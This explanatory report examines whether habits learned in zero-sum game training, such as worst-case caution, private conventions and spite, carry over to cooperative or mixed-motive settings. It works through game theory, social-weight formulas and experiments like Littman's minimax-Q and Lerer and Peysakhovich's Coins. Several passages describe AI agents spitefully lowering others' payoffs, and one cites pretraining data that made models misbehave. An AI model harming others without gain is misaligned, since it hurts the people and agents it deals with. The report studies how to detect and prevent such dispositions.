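# Do dispositions learned in zero-sum training carry over to general-sum interactions?

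## Zero-sum training and what could carry over from it

Zero-sum training means training an AI system in games where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Many of the best-known successes of game-playing AI were in such games, including chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft II. People also use AI systems in general-sum interactions, where both sides can gain or both can lose, depending on what each does. Such interactions occur between a buyer and a seller, two drivers at a junction, or an assistant and the person it assists. Zero-sum training does not determine how a system will behave elsewhere, so habits it learned while beating opponents might or might not carry over.

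Researchers favoured games of pure conflict for practical reasons. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists several: a game with a clear winner is exciting to watch, beating the opponent is a convenient benchmark, stronger opponents provide a ready-made curriculum, and the analysis is simpler. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, roughly estimated the extent of this focus by sorting citations by keyword. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

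### Three classes of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. The participants are called players or agents, and the number each one receives is its payoff. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the payoff is called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, Murphy (2024) sorts games into three classes by their rewards.

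- In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do. In rock-paper-scissors the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0.
- In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward. Two people carrying a table through a doorway both succeed or both fail.
- In a general-sum game the total depends on what the players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who both stay silent serve one year each, and two who accuse each other serve three years each. A suspect who accuses a silent partner goes free, and the partner serves five years.

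A constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to a fixed number other than zero, is strategically the same as a zero-sum game, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's best moves. Strictly speaking, general-sum games include both kinds, since the class places no restriction on payoffs, but the term usually refers to games whose total payoff can vary.

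Most of the famous game-playing agents learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. As Murphy explains, self-play in chess needs only one policy. The policy receives the board as two lists, its own pieces and the opponent's, so swapping the lists lets it play the other side. For zero-sum games in which both players see everything, theorists can prove that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. General-sum games have no such guarantee, and the policies may cycle instead.

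An agent can also train in self-play with copies of itself as partners, so self-play does not require zero-sum payoffs. The famous agents were trained with both, so when such an agent turns out to be a bad teammate, either could be the cause.

### Dispositions and the social weight

A disposition is a pattern in how an agent treats others that also appears in situations outside its training. An agent that hems in its opponent's pieces at chess shows a disposition, and not just a tactic, if it also hems in a partner in a game where this gains it nothing.

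Researchers who measure AI systems similarly distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They estimated the strength of each tendency on one benchmark and used the estimates to predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The predictions worked, which is some reason to think that dispositions are real and measurable. The result is not evidence about zero-sum training, because none of the four tendencies concerned anyone else's payoff.

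Suppose an agent acts to maximize X + λY, where X is its own payoff and Y is another agent's. The number λ, called its social weight, describes its attitude to the other agent's payoff and is positive for a prosocial agent, zero for a selfish one, and negative for a spiteful one. An agent may attach different weights to different people. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) allows for a player who is partly altruistic towards one neighbour and partly spiteful towards another.

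Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used the same formula to vary the game itself. In their version of the negotiation game Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each player has private point values for them. The players exchange messages, and then each submits a secret proposal. If the proposals are compatible, both players score the items they get; otherwise both score nothing. Each player's reward is its own item score plus λ times the other's.

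The two rewards sum to (1 + λ)(X + Y), and their difference is (1 − λ)(X − Y). At λ = −1 the sum is zero, so the game is zero-sum, or strictly competitive. At λ = 1 the difference is zero, so the game is common-payoff, or cooperative. At λ = 0 it is the original game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. If a deal leaves the players with 7 and 4 item points, they receive 11 each in the cooperative game, 7 and 4 in the semi-competitive one, and 3 and −3 in the strictly competitive one.

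In this experiment, the trainers chose λ as part of the reward. An agent's disposition can also be described by a λ, but an observer has to infer it from what the agent does after training. Spite would have carried over if an agent trained at λ = −1 still chose as though λ were negative in a game that rewarded it only for X.

A single number such as λ cannot fully describe how an agent deals with others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate traits, because an agent can be high on both, as in team games, or low on both. λ also leaves out what an agent expects of its partner and how well the agent plays, both of which affect cooperation.

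### Five possible residues

Zero-sum training could teach an agent skills such as looking ahead, following the rules, and predicting what another agent will do. If it did, the agent would score higher in unfamiliar games than it did before training, including games where it has to work with a partner.

Zero-sum training could also leave an agent cautious about worst cases. An agent that plays maximin chooses the action whose worst possible result for itself is best, which is sound against an opponent who gains from its losses. In other games, this rule gives up gains that depend on trust. Suppose working alone gives a certain payoff of 3, while a joint project gives both partners 5 if both join, and anyone who joins alone gets 0. A cautious agent works alone. If the partner visibly commits first, the agent no longer risks joining alone, so it joins. An agent with λ below −0.4 would still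 work alone, leaving the partner with 0.

Private conventions are a third candidate. A convention is an arbitrary way of coordinating, such as driving on the left, that works only with partners who share it. Copies of an agent that train together can come to rely on signals that nobody else understands. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) distinguishes playing with training partners from zero-shot coordination, in which the partner is unfamiliar and there is no time to adjust. An agent that relies on a private convention scores high with copies of itself and low in cross-play, with agents from outside its own training. If the gap closes after some practice together, a convention is the likely explanation. Pure opponents have little use for shared conventions, so these should come mainly from training with teammates.

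An agent is indifferent to the other agent's score when λ = 0. It will not sacrifice a tenth of a point to raise the other agent's score by ten points or to lower it by ten. It cooperates whenever doing so raises its own score.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for telling indifference from hostility, which are easy to confuse. Suppose each year in prison counts as −1 and λ is the weight an agent puts on the other prisoner's payoff. Against a silent partner, accusing gives 0 − 5λ and silence gives −1 − λ, so the agent accuses whenever λ is below 0.25. Against a partner who accuses, the threshold rises to about 0.67. An agent with a positive λ below 0.25 therefore cares somewhat about the other prisoner but still accuses every time.

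The last candidate is spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. The target may be everyone, a particular group, or those who have wronged the agent. They distinguish spite from punishment used as a means to an end, such as deterrence. They suspect that zero-sum games could favour spite, since lowering the opponent's reward in these games directly raises the agent's own score. Spite would show up as harm to another agent that brings the spiteful agent no gain or leaves it worse off.

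### A test with three options

Suppose an agent chooses how to divide points between itself and a stranger. Option A gives each of them 5 points, option B gives the agent 5 and the stranger 1, and option C gives the agent 4 and the stranger 0. The table shows X + λY for several values of the social weight λ, where X is the agent's points and Y is the stranger's.

| Option (agent, stranger) | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.1 | λ = −0.5 | λ = −1 |
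|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B (5, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent strictly prefers B to A only if λ is below 0 (5 + λ > 5 + 5λ), and C to A only if λ is below −0.2 (4 > 5 + 5λ). Choosing B over A therefore shows that the agent will lower the other player's payoff when its own stays the same. Choosing C over A shows that it will give up one point to reduce the other player's payoff by five. The two pairs have to be offered separately because, with all three options available, the agent prefers B to C whenever λ is above −1. An agent with λ = −0.5 would then choose B, and we would not learn that it was also willing to give up a point.

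Psychologists have long used a related test on people, the triple dominance measure. One item, which appears in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, offers three options: 500 for oneself and 100 for a stranger, 500 for each, or 560 for oneself and 330 for the stranger. By the formula, the first option is best when λ is below about −0.26, the second when λ is above about 0.35, and the third, selfish option in between. The measure has nine items, and a person needs six consistent answers to be classified as competitive, prosocial or individualistic.

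How well a test distinguishes competitors from individualists depends on its items. *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, a study of 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, found that competitors tended to choose like individualists when one option served both motives. Used as a test, a zero-sum game has the same defect, because every move that helps a player also hurts the opponent.

The same answers can have several other explanations. A selfish agent is indifferent between A and B and may take whichever comes first, so testing the choice between them needs many trials with the order shuffled. Option A is also the only equal split, so an agent that picks it may care more about equality than about the stranger. *Interactive effects of OXTR and GAD1 on envy-associated behaviors and neural responses* notes the same overlap in the human measure, whose prosocial option both maximises the sum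 of the payoffs and minimises the difference between them. Choosing C is harder to explain away, but an agent might do it because it mistakes the exercise for a contest in which only the margin counts, so the instructions should rule out that reading.

The stranger must also have no history with the agent. In an experiment from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a language model gives 50 points to a partner, learns that the partner gave nothing back, and may then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. The ratio is again one point given up for every five removed, the same −0.2 threshold as in C against A. But a model that takes this option seems to be punishing the partner, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who had done it no wrong.

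Finally, a model might choose C before any zero-sum training, because language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of vengeance. Showing that the choice carried over from zero-sum play therefore requires comparing the same model before and after training, ideally alongside a copy trained for equally long on some other game.

### Which cases are zero-sum

The systems that bear on the question come from games of different classes.

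| Case | What happens in it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Players prepare meals in a shared kitchen | Common-payoff |
| Hanabi | Players see everyone's cards except their own and give hints | Common-payoff |
| Capture the Flag, Dota 2 | Two teams fight each other | Zero-sum between teams, common-payoff within each |
| Diplomacy | Seven powers compete for territory on a map of Europe | Constant-sum among seven players |
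| Generative adversarial network (GAN), original objective | One network produces samples, another tries to tell them from real data | Two-sided zero-sum |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge | Two-sided zero-sum |
| Deal or No Deal | Two players divide a set of items | Any of the three, depending on λ |

Diplomacy is a weaker example of zero-sum training than it first appears, because although the players' scores add up to a fixed total, two players can both gain by taking points from a third. If two allies take five points each from a neighbour, the changes are +5, +5 and −10. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* makes the general point that a third player will typically give at least one pair an opportunity to cooperate, if only against the third. An agent that learns Diplomacy therefore gets practice in alliances, which a chess program never does.

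Overcooked and Hanabi have no opponents. Agents trained only on these games are never rewarded for another player's loss, so if they cooperate badly with strangers, zero-sum training cannot be the cause. They could fail because they rely on private conventions or lack skill. If an agent trained on a team game fails with new teammates in the same way, that failure alone is not evidence of hostility.

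## Worst-case play in games that are not zero-sum

Caution about worst cases has the most theory behind it of the habits that zero-sum training could instill. Outside zero-sum games, such caution can greatly reduce both players' payoffs, but it does not always do so.

### Safety against any opponent

A player who always makes the same move in rock-paper-scissors can lose every round. A player who picks each move with probability one third has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent. This is an example of a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities.

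John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a safe strategy of this kind. Let u(s, t) be the first player's expected payoff when it plays the mixed strategy s and the opponent plays t. The minimax theorem is the equation

max over s of min over t of u(s, t) = min over t of max over s of u(s, t) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee itself. The middle expression is the lowest upper limit the opponent can impose on the first player's payoff. Both equal v, the value of the game.

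It follows that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player a payoff of v. Suppose (s, t) and (s′, t′) are both equilibria. Because t is a best reply to s and the opponent's payoff is −u, no other reply would leave the first player with less, so s guarantees at least v. Similarly, the first player can get at most v against t′. Playing s against t′ therefore gives exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching, so (s, t′) is also an equilibrium.

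This is why self-play works so well for these games. If training settles on an equilibrium, the agent can play its equilibrium strategy against an opponent trained separately, and its expected payoff will be at least v whatever the opponent does.

The argument fails in general-sum games because the other player's best reply is not necessarily the one that leaves the first player with the least. A partner's best reply maximizes the partner's own payoff, but it may also be the best reply for the first player, in which case any other reply could be much worse for the first player. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who keeps left can collide with an oncoming driver who keeps right. Agents that learn a private convention in a common-payoff game have the same problem when they play with agents that did not learn it.

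Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) give a numerical example in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. Their game has two equilibria, which pay (4, 2) and (3, 5), and a mismatch between them pays (0, 0). If each player picks one of the two equilibrium strategies at random, each averages 1.75, whereas either could have guaranteed 2 by playing maximin.

The argument also fails with more than two players, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Any two-player general-sum game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who has no moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The two active players face the same problem as before. A constant total among seven players, as in Diplomacy, therefore does not guarantee safety.

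### The stag hunt

The joint project in the previous section, which pays off only if both partners join, is a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The worst result of hunting stag is 0 and the worst result of hunting hare is 3, so a maximin player hunts hare. Randomizing does not help, since any chance of hunting stag lowers the guarantee below 3. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag yields 4p points on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better whenever p is above 3/4. A maximin player ignores p, so it hunts hare even with a partner who hunts stag nine times in ten, and gives up 0.6 points on average.

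The partner loses more, getting 0 instead of 4 if it hunts stag alone. The cautious player is not trying to hurt it, but someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake the caution for hostility.

### Protecting oneself and holding down a rival

A maximin player maximizes its own worst-case payoff, while a minimax player minimizes the other player's best-case payoff. These are different rules, but they lead to the same choices in zero-sum games because each player's payoff is the negative of the other's. An agent trained only on such games therefore never faces a choice where the two rules differ.

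Outside zero-sum games, the two rules can select different actions. Suppose that, whatever the column player does, action A gives the row player 3 and the column player 3, while action B gives them 2 and 0. Maximin selects A because it gives the row player more. A row player using minimax would choose B because it holds the column player to 0, giving up one point to reduce the other player's payoff by three. An agent that maximizes X + λY, where λ is the social weight, chooses B over A only if λ is below −1/3.

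The stag hunt doesn't separate the two rules. Hunting stag lets the partner earn up to 4, while hunting hare limits the partner to 3, so a minimax player also hunts hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player following either rule accuses, and so does an ordinary selfish player. To tell whether a trained agent is cautious or hostile, an experimenter needs games like the one with A and B, where protecting oneself and harming the other require different actions.

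Hargreaves Heap and Seven make a related distinction between a rule for choosing actions and a preference over results. A player who cares about its margin over the other player, X − Y (the case λ = −1), turns every game into a zero-sum game, in which maximin is the rational way to pursue what the player wants. A cautious player with λ = 0 wants only its own points and pursues them pessimistically.

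### Algorithms with built-in pessimism

Some programs play cautiously because programmers designed them to. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a running estimate, called Q, of the future reward from each action in each state of a game. It values each state by the highest Q of any action there, without accounting for an opponent who is also choosing actions.

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, changed the rule for two-player zero-sum games. His algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for each state s, own action a and opponent's action o. It then values the state by

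V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o),

where π is a mixed strategy and the sum runs over the agent's own actions. After every move, the algorithm shifts its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The pessimism is in the "min": the algorithm values every state as if the opponent will do whatever hurts most. (Despite its name, minimax-Q is a maximin rule in this report's terms, since it protects the agent's own payoff.)

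Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified two-player soccer game, played on a four-by-five grid. He trained two minimax-Q agents and two ordinary Q-learners for a million steps each. One agent of each type practised against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a learner of its own type. He then froze all four policies and played each against a hand-written player. Finally, he trained a new challenger to beat each frozen policy.

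| Learning rule | Practised against | Games won against the hand-written player | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The game is fair, so a fully trained minimax-Q agent should break even with any challenger. These two fell short because a million training steps were not enough. The Q-learner that practised with another Q-learner had the best record against the hand-written player, but it never won a game against a challenger. Littman inspected its defence and found that it suited the hand-written player by luck.

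Caution slowed play here too. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the Q-learner trained against that player finished 11,300 games, while the minimax-Q agent trained the same way finished 6,500. Both won more than 99 per cent of them. The minimax-Q agent took longer to win because it guarded against a skilled opponent even when playing a random one.

Minimax-Q can be run on a general-sum game, but the reason for its "min" no longer applies. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a critical survey, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) call minimax-Q "no longer well motivated" in such games. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, offered two rules. Foe-Q is the same as minimax-Q, while Friend-Q values a state by the highest Q over both players' actions, as if the other player will do whatever is best for the agent.

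In the stag hunt, friend-Q values the game at 4 and hunts stag, while foe-Q values it at 3 and hunts hare. Shoham and colleagues explain that friend-Q suits games with one outcome no player could improve on, while foe-Q suits games with a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither player suffers if the other departs from it. The stag hunt has both, since stag/stag is best for everyone and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. Choosing between the rules therefore requires judging what the other player is like, as well as knowing the payoffs. Friend-Q is not a safe default, because it gets 0 if its partner hunts hare.

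Shoham and colleagues add that when a game has several equally good equilibria, the players would need an oracle to tell them which one to aim for. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman wrote that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

Assuming the worst about opponents has also been a useful way to reduce computation. A program that plays a board game looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. With two opposed players, it can skip, or prune, many branches, because one good reply by the opponent is enough to rule out a move. It can prune far less when there are three or more players, each pursuing its own score. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) discusses a way around this, known as paranoid search, which treats all the opponents as a single enemy.

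Paranoid search assumes that all opponents are allied against the player. This is often false, and Nijssen and Winands note in *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games* that the assumption makes programs too defensive. They compared paranoid search with maxⁿ, in which every player maximizes its own score, and with a third method that lets only one opponent reply. In three-player Rolit, a relative of the board game Othello, with five seconds per move, paranoid search won 66.5 per cent of games and maxⁿ won 0.3 per cent. When they used the same assumptions in Monte-Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulated games and does not use alpha-beta pruning, maxⁿ won 67.3 per cent and paranoid search won 16.6 per cent.

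Most of the other games tested showed the same reversal, though in the tile-laying game Blokus the two assumptions did about equally well under Monte-Carlo search. Paranoid search had been winning because it could look further ahead. Without that advantage, its false assumption about the opponents usually made it lose more often.

### A rule applied afresh and a habit carried over

An agent trained with foe-Q on a stag hunt will hunt hare. The algorithm computes the worst case from whatever payoffs it receives, so earlier games have no effect on the result. A trained neural network, by contrast, has only a learned mapping from observations to actions, unless its designers add a search procedure. Its behaviour in a new game depends on how that mapping extends to situations that were not in its training.

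Even if an agent played chess perfectly, we could not tell from its moves how it would play a game that is not zero-sum. The same moves fit an agent that maximizes its worst-case payoff and an agent that plays the best response to the opponent it expects. In a stag hunt with a partner known to hunt stag nine times in ten, the first agent would hunt hare and the second would hunt stag.

A network trained only with agents that worked against it might also hunt hare because it expects a new partner to let it down. An experimenter can test for this by telling the network the probability p that its partner will hunt stag, and varying p. An agent that is pessimistic but doesn't follow a worst-case rule should switch to stag once it accepts that p is above 3/4, whereas a maximin agent should keep hunting hare even when p is 0.99.

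In Littman's soccer experiments, zero-sum rewards alone did not make agents cautious, even in the game they trained on. All four agents received zero-sum rewards, but only the two with the "min" in their update rule became hard to exploit, and one of those two had practised only against a random player. So the caution came from the learning rule.

That conclusion holds less firmly for other learning methods. Q-learning produces policies that always take the same action in the same state, and in this soccer game every such attack has a perfect defence, so ordinary Q-learners could not have found the safe policy however long they trained. A method that learns mixed strategies and reaches an equilibrium would become safe in the training game without any explicit "min". Littman did not test his agents in a new game, so his experiment cannot show whether either kind of caution would carry over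 to one.

### When two cautious players do better

The economists Hargreaves Heap and Seven argue that maximin does not always put a player at a disadvantage outside zero-sum games. They are interested in people who see the world as zero-sum, and they challenge an old evolutionary argument, which they trace to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition should weed out anyone who does not maximize.

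They compare players who follow maximin (M) with players who follow a Nash equilibrium strategy (N). Let u(M, N) be what a maximin player earns against a Nash player, and so on. Their four conditions are:

- (a) u(M, M) > u(N, N). Two maximin players each earn more than two Nash players do.
- (b) u(M, N) ≥ u(N, M). When the two types meet, the maximin player does at least as well.
- (c) u(M, M) > u(N, M). Against a maximin player, another maximin player earns more than a Nash player does.
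- (d) u(N, N) = u(M, N). Against a Nash player, both types earn the same.

If (a) and (b) hold, and both types meet their own kind equally often, maximin players earn more on average. If (c) holds, a few Nash players cannot invade a population of maximin players. If (d) holds as well, a few maximin players can invade a population of Nash players.

In one of their examples, each player chooses one of three actions without randomizing. The game is symmetric, so one table of a player's own payoffs works for both players.

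| Own action | Other player chooses x | Other player chooses y | Other player chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst results of x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so a maximin player chooses z. In the only equilibrium, both players choose y and get 5 each. Two maximin players get 6 each, so (a) holds. When z meets y, the maximin player gets 4 and the Nash player gets 3, so (b) holds, and (c) holds because 6 is more than 3. Condition (d) fails because a maximin player in a population of Nash players earns 4 while the others earn 5, so it cannot invade.

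One objection to choosing z is that z is not the best reply to itself, but the cautious player gains when its partner switches to a better reply. A partner who knew that the cautious player would choose z could choose x and earn 7. The cautious player would then earn 8, still more than its partner.

In this game, a player using minimax to hold down the other's payoff chooses y, which limits the other player to 5. Choosing x would let the other player get up to 9, and choosing z up to 7. Two minimax players therefore get 5 each, one point less than two cautious players. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least as much as mutual minimax does.

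In another of their games, where players may randomize, all four conditions hold. Two maximin players earn 6.125 each, two Nash players 5.75, and two minimax players 4.5. Surprisingly, two players who each maximize their worst-case margin over the other earn 5.95, also more than the Nash players.

The paper's theorems are meant to show that these examples are not isolated. The main technique is to add a bonus to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action. Such a bonus never changes the player's best replies, so the equilibria stay the same, but it does change the worst cases and therefore the maximin strategies. For any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, one can choose bonuses that leave the equilibrium's payoffs unchanged and make every pair of maximin strategies give both players at least as much. Other theorems give the exact conditions under which mutual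 maximin can be made strictly better for both players than one chosen equilibrium, or than all of them.

The advantage also survives small changes to the payoffs, except in a negligible set of borderline games. Games in which mutual maximin strictly beats every equilibrium have positive volume in the space of possible payoffs exactly when both players have at least two actions and at least one has three or more. No such games exist when each player has only two actions, which rules out the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Most textbook examples are that size, so they may make maximin look worse than it is.

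Maximin is still not a good rule in general. Games in which an equilibrium beats every pair of maximin strategies are just as robust, and they exist even when each player has only two actions. Across all symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, Hargreaves Heap and Seven found no overall winner on condition (a). A maximin player also considers only its own payoffs, so any benefit to its partner is a side effect of the game's payoff structure. Joint scores are therefore a poor measure of caution in trained agents, because two agents that had kept a maximin habit could score badly together in one game and well in another.

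### Cooperative agents from self-play

Self-play can produce cooperation if the designer changes the reward. In the stag hunt, an agent that maximizes X + λY prefers stag when p is above 3/(4(1 + λ)). This threshold is 3/4 for a selfish agent (λ = 0) and 3/8 for an agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own (λ = 1), so a prosocial learner will hunt stag with much less confidence that its partner will too. That fits the conclusion of *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). An agent with λ below −0.25 would hunt hare even if it were certain its partner would hunt stag.

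Prosocial agents are easy to exploit in games where cheating is rewarded. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that cooperates but is not easy to exploit. They ran self-play twice in the same game, once with each agent receiving only its own reward and once with each receiving the sum of both rewards (λ = 1). The first run produced a selfish policy, to use as a safe fallback, and the second produced a cooperative one.

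The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it simulates how the game would continue and estimates how much the partner gained by departing from cooperation. When the running total of these gains passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy until the partner loses more than it gained. This punishment is a deterrent rather than spite, and the agent goes back to cooperating afterward.

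One test game was Coins, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained by selfish self-play learned to take every coin they could, and two such agents averaged 2 points each per game. Two purely cooperative agents averaged 68, and two of the switching agents averaged 63.

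Against a selfish partner, the cooperative agent scored 58 points less than a selfish agent would have, while the switching agent scored only 16 less. A partner of the switching agent earned 33 points more by cooperating than by grabbing. In a version of the video game Pong where a player loses twice as much for conceding a point as it gains for scoring one, agents trained by selfish self-play again competed, while the prosocial pair gently knocked the ball back and forth.

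Coins is a general-sum game, and its selfish agents had no zero-sum training. They hurt each other because they gained a point for each coin and gave no weight to the other player's loss, as λ = 0 predicts. An agent that grabs every coin after zero-sum training may therefore have learned only to be indifferent to the other player's loss, not to seek it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also let new selfish learners practise Coins against fixed partners. Learners paired with a purely cooperative agent learned to exploit it, and learners paired with the switching agent learned to cooperate.

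## Why training on zero-sum games does not separate winning from harming

A chess program that plays to win would make the same moves as one that plays to make its opponent lose, so rewarding a program for wins cannot show which aim it has learned.

### The social weight cancels out

Suppose again that an agent maximizes X + λY, where X is its own payoff, Y is the other player's and λ is the social weight. In a two-player zero-sum game Y = −X, so

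X + λY = X − λX = (1 − λ)X.

If λ is below 1, 1 − λ is positive, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive number doesn't change how policies rank. A selfish agent (λ = 0) maximizes X, a spiteful one with λ = −1 maximizes 2X, and a mildly altruistic one with λ = 0.5 maximizes 0.5X. All three prefer the same policies and earn the same reward, so training on that reward can't distinguish them. Training does eliminate agents with λ = 1, which are indifferent to winning, and agents with λ above 1, which try to lose. The same holds in constant-sum games.

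The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about the two payoffs. Suppose extra effort would raise X by 1, but the agent dislikes that effort as much as losing 1.5 points. A selfish agent won't make the effort. An agent with λ = −1 will, because the extra point is worth 2 to it. If the trainers reward only points, the spiteful agent scores higher, so zero-sum training could slightly favour spite by favouring agents that try harder. An agent with less aversion to effort would do just as well without any spite.

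With more than two players, the rivals' payoffs together add up to −X. An agent that puts the same weight λ on every rival therefore still maximizes (1 − λ)X, and equal hostility towards everyone remains invisible. Unequal weights do not cancel out. With two rivals, B and C, the agent maximizes

X + λ_B·Y_B + λ_C·Y_C = (1 − λ_C)X + (λ_B − λ_C)Y_B.

The last term disappears only if the two weights are equal. Suppose the agent can choose between payoffs of (3, −3, 0) and (2, 1, −3) for itself, B and C. If it puts a weight of 0.5 on B and 0 on C, it values the first option at 1.5 and the second at 2.5, so it picks the second and gets one point less reward. Training on a seven-player game such as Diplomacy can therefore remove a grudge against one power when that grudge lowers the agent's reward, but it cannot remove an equal dislike of all six.

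### Adding a game that reveals the weight

Suppose training alternates between two games. In the zero-sum game, the agent can win, for payoffs of (1, −1), or draw, for (0, 0). In the general-sum game, it can leave the other player alone (0, 0), or give up 1 point to help (−1, 10) or harm (−1, −10) them.

| Social weight | Choice in the zero-sum game | Reward | Choice in the general-sum game | Reward |
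|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | Win | 1 | Help | −1 |
| λ = 0 | Win | 1 | Leave alone | 0 |
| λ = −1 | Win | 1 | Harm | −1 |

Harming is worth −1 − 10λ to the agent, so the agent harms only if λ is below −0.1. It helps only if λ is above 0.1. The second game penalizes generosity as much as spite, and rewarding the agent for its own points in both games therefore favours values of λ between −0.1 and 0.1. If helping or harming lost the agent only 0.1 points, that range would narrow to between −0.01 and 0.01.

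Even then, a network could learn to be hostile in games that look like the first one and neutral in games that look like the second. It would earn full reward in both, so the rewards would not determine how it behaves in a third game.

### What sets the weight instead

A language model starts with dispositions learned from its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI to that text made models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. If a model starts out slightly spiteful or slightly kind, zero-sum rewards alone create no pressure to change that.

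The learning process could still shift λ. In a toy model, a network rates each move as aX + bY, where training adjusts a and b, and λ = b/a. In a zero-sum game Y = −X, so the rating is (a − b)X, and the agent plays better as a − b grows. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each number in proportion to its effect on the result, so it raises a and lowers b by the same amount. Suppose training stops once a − b reaches 4. A network that starts with both at 0 ends with a = 2 and b = −2, so λ = −1. A network that starts with a = 3 and b = 0, because it has already learned to pursue its own score, ends with a = 3.5 and b = −0.5, so λ ≈ −0.14.

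So training can produce spite even when the reward doesn't favour it. But the toy model assumes that the network tracks the rival's payoff separately and that both numbers are equally easy to adjust. A network that tracks only its own score has no b to lower.

Single-agent experiments support the idea that earlier goals matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. They put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted which one agents reached first more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

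Agents were rewarded for reaching an object with a particular shape and colour, but they generally followed shape more than colour. They also kept pursuing features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature, much as a network that already pursues its own score has less to learn from the rival's losses. Swapping the order of the goals could change an agent's preferences considerably, but across all the agents, a model that ignored the order predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young used one type of network and one random seed per agent, and no maze contained another player.

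A rule's simplicity may also affect whether a network learns it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complicated ones. This might favour "raise my score" over "raise my score and lower theirs", but it might equally favour "beat the other player" if the network is trained only on who won. The paper also suggests that the bias may really be towards the most common patterns in the training data, in which case how many games reward harm would matter more than how simple the rule is.

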